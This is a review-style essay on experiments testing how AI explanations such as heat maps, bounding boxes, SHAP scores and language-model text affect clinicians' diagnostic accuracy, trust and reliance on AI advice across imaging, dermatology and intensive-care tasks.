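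The researchers also measured how quickly physicians accepted the AI's advice. They divided the agreement between the physician's final diagnosis and the AI's by the seconds the physician spent on it, and they describe a high value as reliance without verification. Boxes raised this measure by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong (coefficients of 1.37 and 1.32). Boxes make advice easier to check, but physicians seem to have treated them partly as a reason to check less. Physicians didn't seem to notice this effect, since the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnosis.

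Everyone in this experiment saw the advice with an explanation, and nobody recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice. So the results favour boxes over typical examples when the AI is right, but they don't show that either is better than a diagnosis with no explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 experiment, made that comparison with 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists. When the advice was right, annotations on the X-ray led to better decisions, but the benefit was significant only for the internal and emergency physicians. The radiologists were already right on most cases, which left little room for any explanation to help them.

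### Annotated brain scans

The most favourable result for visual explanations comes from a study of head CT scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 clinicians from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull. Fifty were radiologists, and the rest were other physicians and medical trainees. They reviewed 50 patients' scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotated advice reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved diagnoses, particularly on the more difficult scans that showed a bleed.

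Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises the trial as published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI was right on 80% of scans. When its advice was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). At that ratio, a clinician who is right on 80% of such scans unaided would be right on about 88% with the annotated advice.

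The figure of 1.84 includes the benefit of the prediction, so it does not isolate the effect of the annotations. The finding on under-reliance comes closer to doing so. Clinicians can reject good advice only if they have received it, so the natural comparison is with the sessions in which they saw the prediction alone. However, the odds ratio covers only correct advice. Annotations that make doubtful readers more likely to accept a correct prediction might also make them more likely to accept a wrong one, as the boxes on chest X-rays may have done.

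Annotated advice saved little or no time. With correct annotated advice, clinicians read a scan 1.8 seconds faster than without AI, but the interval runs from 3.8 seconds faster to 0.2 seconds slower. Yesil suggests that checking the marked areas used up the time the AI might have saved. If so, this is arguably a good sign, because clinicians were looking at the marked areas before deciding.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. That conclusion depends partly on the mix of cases. With 50 scans and an AI that is right on 80% of them, a reader gets 40 chances to reject good advice and 10 to accept bad advice. If she rejects 10% of the good advice and accepts 30% of the bad, she makes four errors by rejecting good advice and three by accepting bad advice, even though she is three times as likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong.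 In a hospital where the AI is also right most of the time, the total damage is still what matters to patients, but it doesn't show that clinicians are good at spotting the AI's errors.

Other imaging tasks show the same pattern. *Calibrating Reliance*, a 2026 paper, reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI's advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and participants ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

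### Skin photographs: lay people and physicians

The reader can usually see the lesion on a skin photograph without help, but has to decide what it is. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis. The first gave only the prediction and the model's confidence. The second added a heat map made with Grad-CAM, the third added similar images with the same diagnosis, and the fourth added a written explanation from a language model. Unlike the chest X-ray boxes, these explanations came from working software. The research appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026.

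In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, mostly because participants mistook fewer harmless moles for cancer.

| Change in lay people's accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
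|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heat map had little effect on accuracy. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 0.9 points to the gain when the AI was right and 0.7 points to the loss when it was wrong. The text explanation added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 points to the loss, and the increase in the loss was statistically significant (p = 0.035). The formats that helped most when the advice was correct also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they seem to have persuaded people to follow the advice without helping them judge whether it was correct.

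Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right, lay people were more accurate with the text than with heat maps or similar images, most noticeably when the explanations were poor. The AI once misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the text cited the mole's uneven shape, colour and border. These are real warning signs of melanoma, and a lay reader could hardly know that they were too ambiguous here to support the diagnosis. A heat map would have highlighted the same mole without giving reasons for the diagnosis.

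The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of a wide range of skin diseases. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. On their own, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's advice raised this to 33%.

Physicians gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from the language-model text (17.7). *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point gap between the two formats could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). The results give no sign that physicians needed an explanation, but they don't establish that explanations reduced the gain.

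Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy in any format, and they conclude that expertise protected them. This is plausible but hard to establish when the physicians' accuracy without help was so low. Each physician saw wrong advice on two or three photographs. If they would have diagnosed 11.5% of those correctly without help, as they did overall, each would have got about 0.3 right on average, so accuracy could barely have fallen even if they had followed every wrong suggestion. They also put the correct diagnosis first far less often than they would have by copying the AI, so they may have resisted its errors partly because they were reluctant to follow it at all.

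A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task better supports the conclusion. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also found that a larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only when the AI was right (p = 0.037). But this measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge, because someone who ignored the AI's wrong suggestion and made a different mistake would also count as deferential. The same problem affects their finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw any advice. People who know less will more often be wrong where the AI is wrong, so the definition alone would produce some of that link.

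The written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with the text than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). Among lay people, the text worsened this match when the AI was wrong. A better match could be useful even if physicians' diagnoses don't improve, because a physician who doubts a diagnosis that is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

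### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's advice. In half of the design, people answered first, then saw the advice and answered again. In the other half, they answered with the advice on the screen and then reconsidered with it hidden. Everyone therefore made two decisions per photograph.

Final accuracy was nearly the same in both orders, differing by half a percentage point for lay people and two points for physicians, both well within chance. But Xu and colleagues report worse outcomes on cases the AI got wrong when its advice came first. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average with the AI first, which was not significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the groups that saw language-model text.

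Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, treats this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to errors. The concern is reasonable, because a doctor who has not yet formed an opinion has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. But the evidence from physicians is thin. With 153 physicians split across four formats and two orders, each group had about 19 people, so an increase of 19 percentage points is roughly four people. The measure of deference also can't distinguish following the AI from making an independent mistake.

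*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested both the timing of AI help and the effect of adding explanations. Eight sleep professionals each worked through about twelve hours of recordings, marking arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep that show up in the brain's electrical activity. They marked some recordings without AI, some with an AI's suggestions alone, and some with suggestions and explanations. The AI's help was available either from the start or only as a check after they had finished their own marking.

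The explanations resembled a heat map over a signal instead of an image. For each suggested arousal, the display showed the ten most important channels of the recording over the surrounding 60 seconds and highlighted the parts that had contributed most. It left out evidence against an arousal, as Grad-CAM leaves out evidence against a diagnosis. Participants could also see the model's confidence and the threshold above which it reported an arousal.

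Explained suggestions given as a final check improved the marking of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over unexplained suggestions. The final check also made arousal counts, which matter most for the diagnosis, more accurate. However, both the explanations and the final check slowed the work, and most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system as it was or with minor changes.

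These results are encouraging for a design in which the professional works first and then reviews the AI's evidence. But with eight participants, the 30% is a rough estimate, and the importance scores may not have caused the improvement. Someone who can see that the AI was barely above its threshold has a good reason to look again, whichever parts of the signal are highlighted. The comparison in which AI-aided scoring clearly beat unaided expert scoring used the same clinic's standard that the AI was trained on. Experts at different institutions often disagree about arousals, so some of the improvement may come from participants adopting that clinic's habits. Kraft and colleagues sensibly built a second standard from the consensus of several scorers.

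### Why the results differ

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of imaging studies, found that heat maps and similar explanations were more clearly linked to clinicians' opinions of the AI than to their decisions. Some of the inconsistency in the results on decisions probably comes from differences in participants' training. People with less training have more to gain from a correct mark on an image and are less able to reject a wrong one, so an experiment with novices can find large effects in both directions, while one with specialists on easy cases may find no effect.

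Expertise doesn't have the same effect in every study, however. In the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical examples only when the AI displayed high confidence, while radiologists did so only when it displayed low confidence. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were especially swayed by a precise box shown with high confidence, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of a less typical example shown with low confidence. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results. Still, the results suggest that a hospital can't tell whether a display will help all its staff by testing it on one specialty.

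How hard the advice is to check may matter as much as how hard the diagnosis is. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this outside medicine, in five studies. People followed wrong advice less often when the task was hard and the explanation made checking easier, or when the explanation made the AI's mistake obvious. They also followed it less often when they could earn more money for a correct answer. According to the paper, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

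This account fits some of the medical results. A mark on a head scan lets the reader check one spot instead of the whole brain, whereas a heat map over a mole doesn't make the diagnosis any easier to check. The account fits the chest X-ray results less well. Only about a quarter of the physicians who received wrong advice with a box around the supposed abnormality reached the correct diagnosis, even though the box should have made a false alarm easy to spot. Perhaps an ambiguous shadow looks more like disease with a box around it, or perhaps physicians had little reason to spend effort on an online exercise that involved no real patient and paid a ten-dollar gift card.

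The AI's error rate also differed, from one case in six for lay people judging moles to one in four for the chest X-rays. Lay people did better with language-model text than with the prediction alone because the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, and the AI was right five times as often. With the same effects, the text would do worse than the prediction alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. An AI system can be that inaccurate for particular groups of patients, such as those with a rare disease or an unusual presentation, while its average accuracy stays high. The heat map changed accuracy by less than one point whether the AI was right or wrong, so the error rate would hardly affect how it compares with the prediction alone.

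## Trust, confidence and acceptance compared with accuracy

Clinicians want importance scores only partly for the sake of accuracy. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians in Toronto about machine-learning tools that their hospital might introduce. Each clinician imagined a tool that contradicted their own view, such as an alarm for cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. They wanted to know which features lay behind the alarm so that they could compare the model's prediction with their own judgement and justify their decision to patients and colleagues. A display of importance scores can help clinicians justify their decisions without making those decisions more accurate, because they have to justify wrong decisions too.

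The clinicians also expected the important features to agree with current medical evidence, so they were in effect asking for plausible explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, many liked SHAP charts because the scores matched their clinical experience. One was pleased to see a blood marker of heart failure at the top, where they would have put it themselves. Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was.

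Developers often evaluate an explanation display only by asking clinicians whether they like it. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP scores increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heart rhythms. The cardiologists rated finished reports but made no diagnoses with them, so the survey can't show whether the added trust would help patients. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) reports similarly high ratings from five clinicians and warns against treating them as evidence of clinical benefit.

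### Ordering blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) also measured what clinicians did with the advice. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients in written cases, before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. The recommendation came alone, with SHAP scores, or with SHAP scores and an explanation in clinical terms. Each clinician saw six cases in each format. The researchers measured acceptance as weight on advice, as Laxar and colleagues had done in Vienna.

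| Average for all 63 clinicians | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust score | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The first three rows combine averages that the study gives separately for senior doctors, fellows and residents. Every measure rose from left to right, and clinicians who reported more trust and satisfaction also tended to accept more of the advice. This result is useful to a hospital that wants doctors to use a system it has already found to be accurate.

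But none of these measures shows whether the orders improved. Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood and the AI recommends 6. She orders 4 units if her weight on advice is 0.50, and about 5 if it is 0.73. The higher weight reduces her error from 2 units to 1 if the patient needs 6 units, but raises it from 2 to 3 if the patient needs only 2. The acceptance score is the same in both cases, so researchers have to compare the orders with what patients needed to tell whether greater acceptance is an improvement.

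The results by department also suggest that trust can rise without a similar rise in acceptance. In surgical departments, the trust score rose from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with the fullest explanation, at least as much as in medical departments. But acceptance, measured by weight on advice, rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 in surgical departments, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.670), compared with 0.53 to 0.79 in medical departments. The subgroups are small, so this contrast is suggestive at best.

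The third format added medical content and ordinary sentences, and the sentences alone may explain much of its effect. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler importance score, calculated by removing one input at a time, among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood the simpler score better and trusted it more. When the researchers took the format into account, most of this advantage disappeared, and what remained seemed to come from a preference for text over charts. If clinicians respond the same way, a hospital could raise trust in a model by rewriting the display, without changing the model or the scores.

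### More explanation in breast-cancer diagnosis

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, measured correct diagnoses. They asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first read ten images without AI, then ten at each of four levels of AI support, always in the same order. At the first level, the AI gave a diagnosis. The second level added the probability of each diagnosis, the third marked the tumour's estimated location, and the fourth divided the marked area into parts of high and low confidence.

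| What the AI displayed | Trust (5-point scale) | Ease of understanding (5-point scale) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 3.03 | 3.18 | 73.6% |
| With probabilities | 2.98 | 2.89 | 74.1% |
| With tumour location | 3.09 | 3.07 | 66.3% |
| With location and its confidence | 2.89 | 2.71 | 66.8% |

Trust barely changed, and no level differed significantly from the first. Accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points once the AI marked the tumour's location, and the fall was statistically significant (p = 0.005 and 0.009 for the last two levels). Clinicians were still more accurate with any version of the AI than without it. They found the fullest display significantly harder to understand than the diagnosis alone and took longer to decide with it. Average trust was highest at the level with the fewest correct diagnoses, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the fall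 in accuracy.

However, the fixed order makes it hard to attribute this result to the explanations. Clinicians had already read thirty images before they reached the last two levels, so they may have been tired, and the later images may have been harder. Rezaeian and colleagues also recorded the AI's answer as the clinician's own whenever the clinician agreed with it, so measured accuracy depended heavily on how well the AI performed on each set of images. The location came from a part of the system that outlines tumours, separate from the part that makes the diagnosis, so it showed clinicians where a tumour might be rather than giving an importance score for the diagnosis.

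Clinicians trusted the AI 0.75 to 0.94 points more after working with it than they had trusted AI systems beforehand. Trust rose by 0.89 points when the AI gave only its diagnosis, so using the system seems to have mattered more than any explanation.

In another experiment, reported in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), adding an explanation to a model's output did not significantly change health professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding. Most of them already viewed the output alone favourably. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), as finding that clear and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust, while confusing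 ones can have no effect or lower it. Explanations therefore do not always raise trust, so the common claim that they raise trust without improving judgement is too simple.

### What clinicians say and what they do

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, found that clinicians with more favourable attitudes to AI, including more trust in it, consistently accepted more of its recommendations. It also found that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Higher trust ratings may therefore predict greater acceptance of incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones.

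Stated trust and behaviour have also failed to match within individual experiments. The physicians in Vienna recalled trusting the "explaining" system more but followed its estimates no more closely. In the strep throat study, Gomez and colleagues found that clinicians who saw feature-contribution bars trusted the AI's advice less than the familiar Centor score, yet clinicians were more likely to agree with the AI. Gomez and colleagues suspect that professional bodies' endorsement of the Centor score explains some of the difference in trust. If so, a trust rating may partly reflect a tool's reputation.

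Ratings of usefulness have a similar problem. In the intensive-care experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, they did not predict how closely doctors followed the advice. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports a seemingly opposite result. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images and marked them with heat maps.

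Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation, but the second drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Participants became slightly more confident in their own answers when they saw explanations, but their trust in the model and their reliance on it did not change significantly. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

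Some participants improved with explanations and others got worse. Those who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between rated helpfulness and the change in error). This need not conflict with the intensive care result, because Nicolson and colleagues compared ratings with changes in accuracy, while Nagendran and colleagues compared ratings with closeness to the AI's suggested dose. An explanation can help someone by giving them a good reason to reject the AI's advice. But the correlation is based on only ten people, who gave their ratings after the task. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including their age, experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit.

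Clinicians may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. In their review of imaging research, Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists rated their understanding of six kinds of AI output and often overestimated it. They also cover *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), which recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked while an AI gave safe and unsafe advice. The physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

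### Counting favourable studies

The imaging review by Ud Din and colleagues is the broadest test of whether the gap between perception and judgement holds across studies. It covers 51 studies, up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. About three quarters used heat maps or other importance scores. The reviewers recorded the direction of each result wherever a study had measured the outcome directly.

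| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On these counts, explanations improved decisions in 68% of studies and trust in 73%. The figure for decisions is much weaker evidence than it looks, although it seems to contradict the claim that explanations raise trust without improving judgement.

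One reason is that the reviewers accepted studies that compared AI plus explanation with no AI, as well as studies that compared it with AI alone. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The heat maps added only 0.8 of the total 6 percentage points, and that 0.8-point increase was not statistically significant.

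Few studies separated the AI's errors from its correct predictions. Only the six studies in the safety row directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice, for example by including cases that the AI had misclassified. In the decisions row, an explanation that merely increased agreement with the AI could count as a success.

Even the six safety studies are hard to interpret. Both positive results came from designs that prompted clinicians to weigh alternatives, one by presenting arguments for and against a diagnosis and the other by showing similar cases. The reviewers class neither as an importance-score method. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time. The reviewers describe this figure in one place as compliance on deliberately misclassified cases and in another as compliance across all explanation formats. Such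 a high rate would be alarming on misclassified cases, but might be reasonable across all formats if the AI was usually right.

The other negative result is from the breast-cancer experiment, in which accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. Over-reliance probably did not cause this, because clinicians agreed with the AI slightly less when it gave the fullest explanation than when it gave only a diagnosis.

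A larger experiment supports the reviewers' concern about safety, although the reviewers left it out of their counts because people had designed its explanations by hand. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, describes a study that varied whether the advice was right and found that clinicians did better overall with explanations. That benefit could have come entirely from the cases the AI got right, though.

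The studies in the imaging review were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and mostly weak. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in 31 studies, moderate in 13 and low in 8, a total of 52, although the review included only 51. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, so the ratings partly reflect size. Counting positive results also means giving a study of six clinicians the same weight as one of a hundred, and leaving out how large each effect was. Ud Din and colleagues judged the studies too different to combine into one estimate.

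### The average effect of adding an explanation

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people chose between fixed answers, and estimated how explanations affected their accuracy. Most of the tasks, such as identifying edible mushrooms or predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan, were unrelated to health care. The analysis uses the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between people.

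| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Importance scores against AI alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, AI with an explanation would raise it by about 5 points over no AI, but only about 1 point over AI alone. The neurosurgeons' results were in similar proportion. Importance scores did slightly better than the average explanation, but the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

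The estimate for explanations may also be too high. Studies at low risk of bias gave a difference of 0.05, compared with 0.28 for those at high risk. Detecting a true difference of 0.09 between two separate groups would take about 1,900 people in each, far more than any experiment with clinicians has enrolled so far. A small study that reports a large benefit from explanations has therefore probably overestimated the benefit, unless its task was unusually well suited to explanations.

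Medical tasks could be unusual in this way, because clinicians can interpret an explanation using knowledge that most participants in these experiments lacked. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same person worked both with and without explanations, a common design in clinical research, because practice in one condition can affect results in the next. A hospital could therefore reasonably use the pooled figure as a starting estimate, but it would learn more by testing its own system.

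The average also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The experiments behind it found different effects of explanations on how people responded to the AI's errors. In one, people judging the fat content of meals detected the AI's mistakes more often when they saw similar examples. In another, people identifying species of wild bees became more accurate with examples but also tended to trust the AI blindly. In a lending experiment, importance scores sometimes led people to rely too much on wrong predictions, and their decisions were worse than with the prediction alone.

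## What clinicians do when an explanation looks unreasonable

Importance scores should be most useful when the explanation looks wrong, because the clinician then has a reason to doubt a recommendation that might otherwise seem sensible. In the invented case, the emergency doctor thought the model had given her patient's age too little weight. Whether that should make her doubt the 45% risk depends on why the score looks wrong to her, and there are at least four possible reasons.

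### Four reasons why a score can look wrong

The model may rely on a shortcut. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of recorded variables, which its developers had not selected beforehand. A visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. Staff or relatives presumably call a priest when they already expect the patient to die, so the model could go wrong in a hospital where customs differ.

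The pattern may instead be real but caused by how hospitals treat their patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example, a pneumonia model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but nobody could see what it had learned. Another system learned readable rules from the same records, including the one about asthma. Doctors traced that rule to the practice of sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers decided the neural network was too risky to use, since it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had spotted.

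To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on an ordinary ward 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma would die, and 16% of those with asthma. Intensive care halves the risk. If hospitals send every patient with asthma to intensive care and nobody else, 8% of patients with asthma will die and 10% of the others. A model trained on these hospitals' records will predict a risk two percentage points lower for patients with asthma. That prediction is accurate as long as hospitals keep treating these patients the same way. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would send patients with asthma home first, even though their risk without intensive care is 16%.

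A third possibility is that the explanation method misreports the model. In the 2023 sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, the list of features did not measure what had raised or lowered the suggested dose, and doctors who found the features implausible could not tell whether the model or the list was at fault. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers created this situation deliberately by shuffling the explanations while leaving the recommended doses unchanged.

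Finally, the clinician may be mistaken. A doctor who sees a negative score for a raised lactate might conclude that the model is handling the blood test incorrectly, when the score is negative because the model compares her patient with intensive-care patients whose lactate is even higher. The model may also have found a real pattern that she doesn't know about. Finding such patterns is part of the case for medical AI, so a model whose explanations never surprised anyone might add little.

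| Why the score looks wrong | Does it describe the model correctly? | What this means for the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Yes | Unreliable wherever the shortcut stops working |
| Effect of treatment | Yes | Possibly accurate under usual care, but unsafe for deciding who needs that care |
| Faulty explanation method | No | May be sound |
| Mistaken clinician | Yes | May be sound |

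The doctor sees the same odd score in all four cases. Developers could narrow down the cause by changing the input and rerunning the model, computing the score with another method, or checking how hospitals had treated similar patients. The doctor can't do any of this while the patient waits. The people who caught the asthma pattern were still developing the system, had a rule that covered all patients, and could ask doctors about it. A small negative score for asthma on one patient's screen would have been much easier to miss.

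### Biased models with visibly wrong heat maps

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues ran the largest test of whether clinicians notice a shortcut, published in *JAMA* in December 2023. They created the shortcuts deliberately and showed the clinicians heat maps that revealed them. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023.

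Each clinician worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. The first two cases came without AI predictions and served as the baseline. Of the other seven, six came with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

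Three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used a biased one. Syfrah, which reproduces the trial's registration, describes three versions of the bias, of which each clinician saw only one:

- the pneumonia model gave a high score to every patient aged 80 or over;
- the heart failure model gave a high score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more;
- the COPD model gave a high score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

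The standard model made the predictions for the other two diagnoses. All scores ran from 0 to 100. Clinicians in the heat-map group saw a Grad-CAM map for any diagnosis that scored above 50, so they always saw one with the biased model's false alarms.

In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the standard model's map covered the lung for a patient who had pneumonia. The researchers trained the biased model to predict age, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where the X-ray shows the low bone density of old age. The biased model's maps were faithful to the model but implausible as explanations of pneumonia, a combination that should give clinicians the best chance of catching a bad model.

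AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the resulting accuracy, which matches the changes that The Hospitalist reports.

| | Correct diagnoses | Change from baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

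The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points, mostly by leading them to diagnose conditions that patients did not have. Heat maps recovered about 2 of those points, which was not statistically significant. They added 1.5 points when the model was sound, so they seem to have been only slightly more useful, if at all, when they showed an obvious fault.

The experiment could have missed a small benefit from the heat maps. Each group made nearly 700 judgements of a diagnosis on which the model was biased (three for each of about 230 clinicians). If we treat these as independent, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 5 points either way, so the heat maps could have done slight harm or recovered 7 points of accuracy. By the same calculation, the experiment would reliably have detected a recovery of about 7 points, or two thirds of the accuracy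 lost to the biased model, but would usually have missed a recovery of 2 or 3. The University of Michigan's summary, that clinicians can't catch bad advice even with an explanation, is therefore a little too strong. The experiment is still strong evidence against using heat maps as the main protection against a biased model, because even the most favourable estimate leaves clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

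According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This review protects patients only if clinicians can recognise bad logic.

### Why the maps did not warn them

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. Several things may have kept clinicians from noticing, although the experiment did not test them separately.

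When a map highlights the collarbones, the clinician has to infer that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. According to AuntMinnie, two thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many of them may never have considered this chain of reasoning. Comparing the map with a display that includes the sentence "this prediction depends mainly on signs of the patient's age" would help show whether clinicians fail to understand the map or understand it but fail to act on it.

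Clinicians may also have excused odd maps because Grad-CAM is coarse. Even a sound model's map can highlight areas outside the lungs, so a clinician who has seen a few such maps could reasonably blame the method rather than the model when one highlights bones.

Spotting a bad reason doesn't give a clinician the right answer. An 85-year-old who is short of breath may well have pneumonia, even if the model relied on the wrong features. If the clinician dismisses the explanation, she has to use her own judgement, but she has already seen a high score for pneumonia. To escape its influence fully, she would have to disregard the score, which is harder than noticing that the explanation is odd.

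### Noticing a dangerous dose

Doctors did far better when the error was visible in the recommendation itself. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. They then saw the AI's suggested doses on a screen, with four kinds of explanation, and could revise their own choices.

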